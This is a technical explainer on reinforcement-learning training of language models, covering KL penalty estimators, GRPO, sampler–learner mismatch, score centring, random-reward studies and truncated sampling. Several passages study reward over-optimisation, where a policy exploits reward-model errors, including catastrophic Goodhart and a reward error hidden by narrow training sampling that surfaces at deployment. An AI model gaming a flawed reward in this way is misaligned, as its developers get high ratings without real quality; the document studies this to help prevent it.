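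The methods gave different results when the models were far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone. Training with the $k_3$ loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the full gradient, which also includes later tokens, reduced it faster still.

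In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with the leave-one-out baseline and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1.

| Version | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ as a loss | Zero | Unstable at some weights for Qwen, and at all but one for Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
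| $k_3$ as a loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best final results of the four |

At a weight of 0.05, Qwen with $k_1$ in the reward beat Qwen with the $k_3$ loss by a relative 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. Popular implementations of GRPO use $k_3$ as a loss.

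Both papers used verifiable rewards, so neither shows how well a penalty limits the exploitation of a learned reward model. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, larger penalty weights made the final results worse. In a further test on predicting the behaviour of code, training without a penalty worked best. This is plausible when the reward is nearly free of errors, because the penalty has little to protect against. With a flawed reward model, the ranking could be different.

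### The penalty in the reward under GRPO

Putting $k_1$ in the reward causes a new problem when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1. After subtracting $\beta\ell$, their rewards differ only because of their log-ratios, and the division cancels $\beta$. A penalty weight of 0.001 then gives the same advantages as a weight of 1.

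Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems this way in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, and all three collapsed. The good results of Shah and colleagues are consistent with this, because they used a baseline without the division. Yao and colleagues recommend computing GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and then subtracting $\beta \sum_{j \ge t} \ell_j$ from the advantage of each token $t$. This keeps the penalty out of the normalisation and includes the later tokens that a token-by-token loss leaves out.

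The results, again with verifiable rewards, depended on the model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 63.9% within 16 attempts under this method, compared with 51.3% under the usual penalty loss and 53.1% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better under the usual loss, solving 46.5% compared with 41.1% under this method.

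### The best policy under a correct penalty

The penalised objective has a known optimum. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*).$$

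$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. At that point, $r - \beta\ell$ has the same value for every output, so its covariance with the score is zero and training stops.

In this formula, a reward error of $\delta$ multiplies an output's unnormalised weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Errors that differ between outputs therefore change their relative probabilities despite the penalty, and the change is larger when the penalty is weaker.

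We can compute the optimum exactly for the three-output policy with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and ratings 1, 0 and 2. The last column shows the optimum when the penalty uses the reversed divergence, whose gradient the $k_3$ loss follows. Tang and Munos give that optimum as $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda^* - r)$, where the constant $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

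| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Average rating, correct penalty | True reward, correct penalty | True reward, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.634 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.611 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.435 | 0.279 |

With the correct penalty, the true reward is highest at a weight of about 1.8. At weights below about 0.91, the optimal policy has a higher average rating than the starting policy but a lower true reward. A correct penalty thus limits over-optimisation only if its weight is large enough, and developers cannot determine the right weight from the ratings. In this example, stopping unpenalised training at the right moment would work better than any penalty, because the true reward reached about 0.70 before it declined, compared with 0.634 at the best penalty weight.

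The same weight can restrain the model by different amounts under the two penalties, so they are easier to compare at the same average rating. At an average rating of 1.0, the true reward is 0.634 with the correct penalty and 0.600 with the reversed one. The gap can be much larger for rare outputs. If the reference model produced C once in a million times, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ would produce it about once in 100,000 times with the correct penalty, but 58% of the time with the reversed one. Sampled training might take a very long time to reach that 58%.

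### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even a correctly implemented penalty fails in principle if very large reward errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the ratings of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average rating and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model.

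Their construction raises the probability of ratings above some high value $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs alone then contribute at least $c$ to the average rating. If $q(t)$ is their probability under the reference model, the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

For $c = 5$ and a heavy tail $q(t) = t^{-3}$, the divergence is about 0.01 at $t = 10{,}000$ and about 0.00014 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so higher ratings require less divergence. With an exponential tail $q(t) = e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 5 however large $t$ becomes. A heavy tail makes $Z(x)$ in the optimum above infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no upper limit and no best policy exists.

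If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence must have nearly the same average true reward as the reference model. Reward errors can therefore produce a policy with an enormous average rating and almost no improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The result holds even if the errors depend on the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. In the example with $t = 10{,}000$, the reference model produces the decisive outputs once in $10^{12}$ samples, so a policy gradient would have to reach them through more common outputs with smaller errors.

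A policy trained with a KL penalty can get worse even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. The independence assumption is doubtful. In the example of the three-output policy, the errors are bounded, but the largest one falls on a bad output, and a weak penalty makes the policy worse.

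Errors that average to zero at every level of quality can also cause failure. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, and there is no error for the rest. The highest ratings come almost entirely from outputs near the average with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher ratings brings the average true reward back to zero.

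Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the ratings of two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's ratings of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. So were Pythia's ratings of random token sequences, but it was unclear whether Starling's ratings of such sequences were. In a search for token sequences with extreme ratings, the highest rating was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average rating by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

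This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the main problem with these two models. But it concerns ratings, so the tails of the errors can only be inferred. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true reward explains the over-optimisation others have observed, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds.

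Bounding the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it would also ignore real differences beyond the bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises rare but extreme shifts in probability more heavily. The optimal policy then reweights the reference model by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential. For a fixed divergence, this keeps the average rating finite under a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as $t^{-3}$. This limits how far the rating can rise, but a policy can still lose true reward within that limit.

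## What changes when samples come from a different distribution

The expected-score identity requires sampling outputs from the same distribution whose log-probabilities the update differentiates. Large training systems rarely meet this condition exactly, because they generate outputs with one program and compute gradients with another, often using different versions of the weights. The expected score is then no longer zero, and a constant added to the reward, such as the arbitrary offset in a reward model's ratings, can change what the policy learns.

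### Drift and signal

Let $q$ be the sampler and $\pi_\theta$ the learner. By the definition of covariance, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r\, s_\theta] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[s_\theta]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_{q}(r,\, s_\theta)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the signal term depends on which outputs earn higher rewards. The drift term depends on the rewards only through their mean, and its direction comes from the expected score:

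$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s_\theta] = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

A step along the expected score therefore makes the learner more like the sampler. The drift moves the learner towards the sampler if the mean reward is positive and away from it if the mean reward is negative.

In the earlier three-output example, the learner's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the sampler's probabilities are 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, the expected score with respect to the logits is the sampler's probabilities minus the learner's, which is (−0.01, 0, 0.01).

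| Rewards of A, B, C | Drift | Signal | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | (−0.008, 0, 0.008) | (0.112, −0.243, 0.131) | (0.104, −0.243, 0.139) |
| 101, 100, 102 | (−1.008, 0, 1.008) | (0.112, −0.243, 0.131) | (−0.896, −0.243, 1.139) |
| −99, −100, −98 | (0.992, 0, −0.992) | (0.112, −0.243, 0.131) | (1.104, −0.243, −0.861) |

With 100 added to every reward, a mismatch of one percentage point is enough to lower the logit of A, the only good output. Subtracting 100 instead raises A's logit and lowers C's, which helps only because this sampler produces C slightly too often.

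The leave-one-out baseline removes this drift. Its average contribution under the sampler is $\mathbb{E}_q[r]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s_\theta]$, so subtracting it leaves the covariance, and the free constant $c(x)$ of a Bradley–Terry reward model cancels as before. A baseline shared by all prompts does not remove it. Suppose the ratings average 4 on one prompt and −2 on another, and the baseline is the overall mean of 1. The learner then drifts towards the sampler on the first prompt and away from it on the second, even though the difference between the two averages is meaningless.

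### Where the mismatch comes from

Two programs with identical weights can compute different probabilities because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where $(0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3$ but $0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2$. The sampler produces text token by token, while the learner processes a finished text in parallel, so they may add the same numbers in a different order. Software that fixes the order exists, but it uses the hardware less efficiently.

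Quantisation makes the difference between the sampler and learner larger. To save memory and time, developers store the sampler's weights and intermediate results with fewer bits than the learner's. Separate codebases can also contain different bugs. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, the sampler and learner can choose different subnetworks for the same token.

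Stale weights also cause mismatch, as in DeepSeek's sixteen updates on one set of outputs. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the learner trains, and some programming tasks take hours or days, so parts of one output can come from different versions of the policy. Decoding settings such as temperature and top-p also change the sampling distribution. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe mismatches unrelated to next-token probabilities. Converting text back into tokens can give a different token sequence, and postponing long outputs or filtering them by reward changes which outputs reach the batch.

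Li and colleagues separate the effect of stale weights from that of numerical differences. With $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the learner's program run on the sampler's weights,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

In their training runs, the numerical discrepancy of a quantised sampler stayed at about 0.02 per token. The policy lag of a sampler with stale weights grew roughly a hundredfold within 40 steps, because every update moved the learner further from those weights.

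### Why subtracting the group mean leaves drift

The update adds up the scores of individual tokens, and drift can arise after every prefix. For a prefix $h$, let $\bar s(h) = \sum_v q(v \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h)$ be the expected score of the next token under the sampler. The expected update from that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r\, s_t \mid h] = \mathbb{E}_q[r \mid h]\;\bar s(h) + \operatorname{Cov}_q(r,\, s_t \mid h).$$

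A baseline removes the drift here only if it equals the average reward of outputs that continue from $h$, but the group mean averages the reward over all outputs to the prompt.

Suppose half of all answers start with a right idea and earn a reward of 1, and the other half start with a wrong idea and earn 0. The next word is "so" or "thus" and has no effect on the reward. The learner chooses "so" 50% of the time and the sampler 60%. After subtracting the mean reward of 0.5, answers with the right idea have an advantage of 0.5, and the expected update to the learner's logit for "so" is $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.05$. For answers with the wrong idea, it is −0.05. The learner should not change its choice of word, but the updates move its probabilities towards the sampler's after a right idea and away from them after a wrong one.

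Errors in a learned reward model can cause drift in the same way. If the reward model overrates answers with bulleted lists, the expected advantage rises as soon as the policy starts a list, and the learner drifts towards the sampler in the text that follows. This follows from the algebra, but the experiments on mismatch described below don't measure how large the effect is, because they all use verifiable rewards.

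PPO's value network supplies a baseline for each prefix. This baseline would remove the drift if the network's predictions were exactly right for the sampler's outputs, but an inaccurate network leaves some of it.

### Why drift accumulates

A learner drifting towards a fixed sampler stops drifting when it matches the sampler. In reinforcement learning, however, the system regularly copies the learner's weights to the sampler, and any numerical bias in the sampler then applies to the new weights.

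A policy with two tokens and a constant reward of 1 shows the difference. The learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for the first token. The sampler always adds 0.1 to that token's log-odds, so it starts with a probability of 0.525. If the sampler never changes, the learner stops at 0.525. If the system copies the learner's weights to the sampler after every step, the sampler's log-odds stay 0.1 above the learner's. With a learning rate of 1, the expected updates then take the learner to a probability of 0.9 after about 136 steps, and it keeps moving towards 1 even though both tokens earn the same reward.

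Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a small artificial change to the sampler's weights. When they kept refreshing the sampler, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centred rewards. When they never refreshed it, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. Negative rewards cause a separate problem with a fixed sampler, because the sampler keeps producing outputs that the learner has already made improbable, and the learner can lower their log-probabilities without limit.

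### Importance ratios and their variance

The standard correction multiplies each sample by its importance ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, r\, s_\theta\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r\, s_\theta = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

This weighting recovers the exact gradient if the sampler can produce every output that the learner can. The weighted scores then average to zero, so the drift disappears.

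Weighting samples by their probability ratios increases the variance of the estimate. The ratio for a whole output is the product of its token ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose the square of each token's ratio averages 1.01 and the ratios are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the square of the product averages $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be roughly as informative, is the number of outputs divided by this average, so it would take about 21,000 outputs to get an effective sample size of one.

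Many systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio. As Han and Hu explain, this estimates the gradient of a different objective. The ratio corrects the choice of that token, but the prefix before it and the text after it still come from the sampler. A small enough step is then guaranteed to improve on the sampler's policy, but not on the current learner's. If the sampler is worse than the learner, for instance because of quantisation, the learner can get worse and still satisfy this guarantee.

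### How clipping brings drift back

Even single-token ratios can be very large when a token is rare under the sampler but more likely under the learner, so developers limit them. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a value such as 2, and masked importance sampling ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a chosen range.

Suppose the learner gives a rare token a probability of 0.04 and the sampler gives it 0.01. The expected score for the rare token's logit is $0.01 - 0.04 = -0.03$ without a correction. The full ratio of 4 brings it to zero. With the ratio capped at 2, it is

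$$0.01 \times 2 \times 0.96 \;-\; 0.96 \times 0.04 = -0.0192,$$

so the cap brings back 64% of the drift. A constant in the reward then affects the update again.

Han and Hu propose to estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, because a covariance does not change when a constant is added to the reward. Whether this requires any extra work depends on the kind of ratio. Let $Y_j$ be the weighted score of output $j$, with one ratio for the whole output. Deviations from the group mean $\bar r$ sum to zero, so for any fixed vector $\mu$,

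$$\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)(Y_j - \mu) = \sum_j (r_j - \bar r)\,Y_j.$$

Subtracting the group mean is enough, and subtracting the expected score as well makes no difference. But with a separate ratio for each token, the expected weighted scores depend on the prefixes an output passes through, so their sum differs between outputs. Subtracting only the group mean then leaves a bias of $\operatorname{Cov}_q\big(r, \sum_t \bar s(h_t)\big)$, where $\bar s$ now stands for the expected weighted score. Han and Hu recommend subtracting both means in this case.

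Han and Hu's result for whole-output ratios is consistent with the example with "so" and "thus". Constants in the reward do not affect the covariance for a whole output, but that covariance still contains drift that varies from prefix to prefix. Their paper is purely theoretical and reports no training runs.

### Score centring

Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift by subtracting the sampler's expected score from each token's score:

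$$\tilde s_t = s_t - \bar s(h_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}_q[r\,\tilde s_t \mid h_t] = \operatorname{Cov}_q(r,\, s_t \mid h_t)$$

The subtracted term depends on the prefix but not on the sampled token, so there is no random ratio that can become very large. When the sampler and learner have the same distribution, the subtracted term is zero and score centring has no effect.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3 models, that is about 152,000 numbers per position, and a batch of 1,024 outputs with 32,000 tokens each would take up 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens, a set $H$, and assume that the sampler's remaining probabilities are proportional to the learner's:

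$$\bar s \approx \sum_{v \in H} q_v s_v + \rho \sum_{v \notin H} \pi_v s_v, \qquad \rho = \frac{1 - \sum_{v \in H} q_v}{1 - \sum_{v \in H} \pi_v}$$

By the expected-score identity, the learner's scores average to zero over the whole vocabulary. The sum over the tokens outside $H$ is therefore minus the corresponding sum inside it, and the formula becomes

$$\bar s \approx \sum_{v \in H} (q_v - \rho\, \pi_v)\, s_v.$$

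This needs only 128 scores per position. In the experiments, it trained as well as the exact version, and its total running time was within 1% of the other methods'. Score centring can also be combined with truncated or masked ratios by subtracting the expected weighted score instead of the expected score.

### How well the corrections work

In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin compared score centring with eight corrections based on importance ratios. All the methods used the same objective, with group-centred rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. On Countdown, they trained Qwen3-0.6B three times with each method and added random noise of three sizes to the sampler's weights. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and 40 at the highest. At the highest level, only score centring, alone or combined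 with ratios, trained stably.

They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with a quantised sampler. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training worked, reaching 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also reduced the sampler's cache of earlier tokens to 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centring reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

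The large difference appears only in that harshest setting, where score centring had four runs and truncated importance sampling had three. Marek and Ryabinin used severe mismatches and outputs of at most 1,024 tokens as a substitute for long training with milder mismatches. They expect small drift to accumulate to the same effect over a longer run, but did not test this.

Score centring works less well when the sampler's weights are stale. When Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, combining score centring with importance ratios worked better than score centring alone. Li and colleagues found the same in 40-step runs on Countdown. The table shows the test accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the sampler and learner matched.

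| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring removes the drift, but the covariance is still computed under the sampler's distribution. Suppose the three-output learner has moved to probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, while a stale sampler still uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the signal term for the logit of B is $0.3 \times (0 - 0.8) = -0.24$. With fresh samples it would be $0.05 \times (0 - 1) = -0.05$. Because the stale sampler keeps producing B, the update pushes B down almost five times as hard as fresh samples would. This widens the gap between learner and sampler, which makes the next update even less accurate.

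Importance ratios counteract this loop only while they stay moderate. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B and a stale sampler, the effective sample size fell below half of the batch at step 11, after which the learner moved away from the policies trained on fresh samples. Its accuracy fell from an initial 33.4% to 0.5% by the end. Li and colleagues therefore propose centring the score to handle the numerical discrepancy, clipping the ratio to handle the policy lag, and copying the learner's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half of the batch. This combination reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh samples. Without the copying, two of three runs collapsed because the learner had shifted to tokens that the stale sampler almost never drew, and reweighting cannot correct behaviour on prefixes missing from the data.

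Drift therefore explains most of the damage from quantisation, but not all of that from stale weights. Correcting the mismatch doesn't protect against errors $\delta$ in a reward model in either case. Score centring leaves $\operatorname{Cov}_q(\delta, s_t \mid h_t)$, and exact importance ratios restore $\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(\delta, s_\theta)$, so a policy can still exploit any error that varies with its choices.

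### Training on random rewards

A reward decided by a coin flip is independent of the output, so its covariance with the score is zero under any sampler. With fresh samples the drift is also zero, so the reward should not change the policy on average.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless found large gains from a random reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards based on the correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised accuracy by 24.1 points. When every answer earned 0, nothing changed, as expected when all advantages are zero.

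These gains appeared only with certain models and tests. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random or incorrect rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random or other spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. A reward that carries no information cannot have favored code, so something else in the training algorithm must have made the habit stronger.

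Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. GRPO takes over PPO's clipped objective,

$$\min\big(w\,\hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $w$ is the token's ratio between the learner and the policy that produced the output. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once $w$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, while a token with a negative advantage continues to contribute. With random advantages of 1 and −1, a token whose ratio has reached 1.3 receives an update of 0 half of the time and $-1.3\,s_t$ the other half. The advantages average to zero, but the clipped updates do not.

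This push back affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it applies to a token that starts at probability 0.01 once that probability exceeds 0.012, but never to one that starts at 0.9, because 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, which raises accuracy if those likely outputs happen to be correct.

### Disputes over the random-reward results

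Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared training algorithms under random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with the leave-one-out method and REBEL, neither of which uses PPO's clipping heuristic, but it could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. On a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while REINFORCE did not. These results fit the covariance argument well, since the effect appears with the algorithms that modify the plain policy gradient. They also show that the bias does not always improve a model.

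Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping has an effect but dispute how it works. They derive upper limits on the clipping bias and argue that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the policy more confident by lowering its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. They also find that lower entropy does not by itself raise accuracy. Their experiments show gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the view that only Qwen-Math models benefit.

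Another explanation is data contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B (reported in *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers once it has learned the expected format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement.

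Part of the measured gain may also come from a low baseline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the study in a critique of reinforcement-learning papers that compare their trained models with understated results for the original models. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model given a better prompt.

*Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination and clipping can both be involved. Contamination would explain why a model's existing habits lead to correct answers on MATH-500, and clipping would explain why an uninformative reward strengthens those habits. The gains that Chen and colleagues reported in other model families are harder to explain this way.

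The experiments use rewards assigned by a rule or a random number generator. Random rewards are a poor model of a learned reward's errors, because a reward model gives the same answer the same rating every time, so its errors can covary with the score. We can therefore learn little about how a policy exploits a reward model from an improvement under random rewards, but such an improvement does show that a rise in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that the reward was informative.

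## Sampling temperature and truncated sampling

Developers choose the temperature and the truncation rule, unlike rounding errors and stale weights, whose effect on the sampler is hard to predict. This makes the sampler a known function of the learner's distribution, so simple algebra gives the direction of the drift and an exact correction for it. These settings also determine which outputs the reward model scores during training, and therefore which of its errors can affect the policy.

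### The samplers

After a given prefix, let $z_v$ be the learner's logit for token $v$ and $\pi(v)$ its probability at a temperature of 1. A sampler with temperature $T$ draws from

$$q_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}} = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w \pi(w)^{1/T}}.$$

A truncated sampler keeps a set $S$ of tokens and rescales their probabilities by their total, $\pi(S)$:

$$q_S(v) = \begin{cases} \pi(v)/\pi(S) & \text{if } v \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

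Top-k and top-p differ only in how they choose $S$. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes two more rules. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability, and ε-sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

### One policy under four samplers

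The table shows how the samplers change the update for the three-output policy, which has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a constant reward of 1, the expected update to the logits is the sampler's probabilities minus the learner's. The last two columns use the flawed reward model, which rates A, B and C as 1, 0 and 2. "Centred" means after score centring, which removes the drift.

| Sampler | Probabilities of A, B, C | Constant reward of 1 | Flawed reward, uncorrected | Flawed reward, centred |
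|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.120, −0.240, 0.120) | (0.120, −0.240, 0.120) |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | (0.183, −0.104, −0.078) | (0.287, −0.248, −0.039) | (0.136, −0.162, 0.026) |
| Top-2 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | (0.067, 0.033, −0.100) | (0.267, −0.200, −0.067) | (0.222, −0.222, 0) |
| $T = 2$ | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | (−0.127, 0.034, 0.093) | (−0.043, −0.258, 0.300) | (0.067, −0.287, 0.220) |

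Under top-2 sampling, a constant reward lowers the logit of C even though the policy never draws C. Each draw of A or B lowers the logits of all the other outputs, and C's logit would rise only if C were drawn.

### A reward error that training does not reach

In the top-2 row, the reward model and the true reward give the same update because they disagree only about C. The uncorrected update lowers the logit of C by 0.067. That is the right direction here, but the update would be the same if C were the best output. The centred update does not change the logit of C.

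Suppose training uses top-p sampling with $p = 0.85$ and the centred update. The sampler initially keeps A and B, and training raises the probability of A. Once that probability reaches 0.85, the sampler produces only A and training stops. The learner's full distribution still gives C a probability of 0.064. If developers deploy the model without truncation, about one answer in 16 is C, or about one in eight at a temperature of 1.5. The training logs contain no sign of this, and the reward model would score C highest.

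Top-2 sampling only delays the problem. B's probability falls until it equals C's, after about 10 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps, as before). At that point A has a probability of 0.9, well above the roughly 0.70 it reached under full sampling. Then C replaces B in the top two, the sampler's average rating jumps from 0.95 to 1.05, and every further update favours C. After another 12 units, C is as likely as A.

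Sampling at $T = 2$ has the opposite effect, raising the centred push towards C from 0.12 to 0.22 and lowering the push towards A from 0.12 to 0.07. Broad sampling brings the error into the training outputs, where it does more damage but is easier to notice.

Narrow sampling can therefore hide a reward error that broader sampling at deployment will reach. This result is derived for a policy with three outputs, and the experiments below cannot confirm it because they all use verifiable rewards.

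### Matching the learner to the sampler

The drift disappears if the learner computes its log-probabilities under the sampler's distribution. For temperature sampling, this means dividing the learner's logits by $T$ before the softmax. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is then $(e_y - q_T)/T$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. This gradient averages to zero over the sampler's draws. For the flawed reward at $T = 2$, the expected update is (0.033, −0.144, 0.110), which is the centred update from the table divided by 2.

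For truncation, the learner computes each token's probability over the kept set only. This is support renormalisation, and its score is the centred score:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)} = s_\theta(y) - \frac{\sum_{v \in S} \nabla_\theta \pi(v)}{\pi(S)} = s_\theta(y) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q_S}[s_\theta(v)]$$

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), point out this equivalence with Marek and Ryabinin's method. They also implemented both versions on a small model and found that the gradients matched up to rounding error.

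Restricting the learner's vocabulary predates the current interest in mismatch. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced NLPO, an algorithm that renormalises the policy over a top-p vocabulary. It takes that vocabulary from a copy of the policy that it updates only periodically.

The learner also needs the set of tokens the sampler kept. It can apply the truncation rule again to its own logits, but small numerical differences then produce a slightly different set. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the sampled token fell outside the recomputed set about 0.06% of the time, and they added it back to the set. Alternatively, the kept set can be recorded during sampling and replayed during training, a method *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek wanted truncation during training to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming optimisation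 targets, and found that top-p sampling with the replayed mask kept the language of the outputs consistent.

That training run used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model for general tasks. The model scored answers against a separate list of criteria for each prompt, so mask replay has already been used with model-based rewards. However, the reported benefit is in language consistency and is not evidence about hidden reward errors.

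A corrected learner maximises the expected reward of the tempered or truncated policy. The same parameters are not guaranteed to do well at another setting, so developers who correct the mismatch this way have a reason to deploy the model with the sampler they used in training. The gradient is also computed with the kept set held fixed, so it does not reflect the jump in the average rating when C replaced B in the set.

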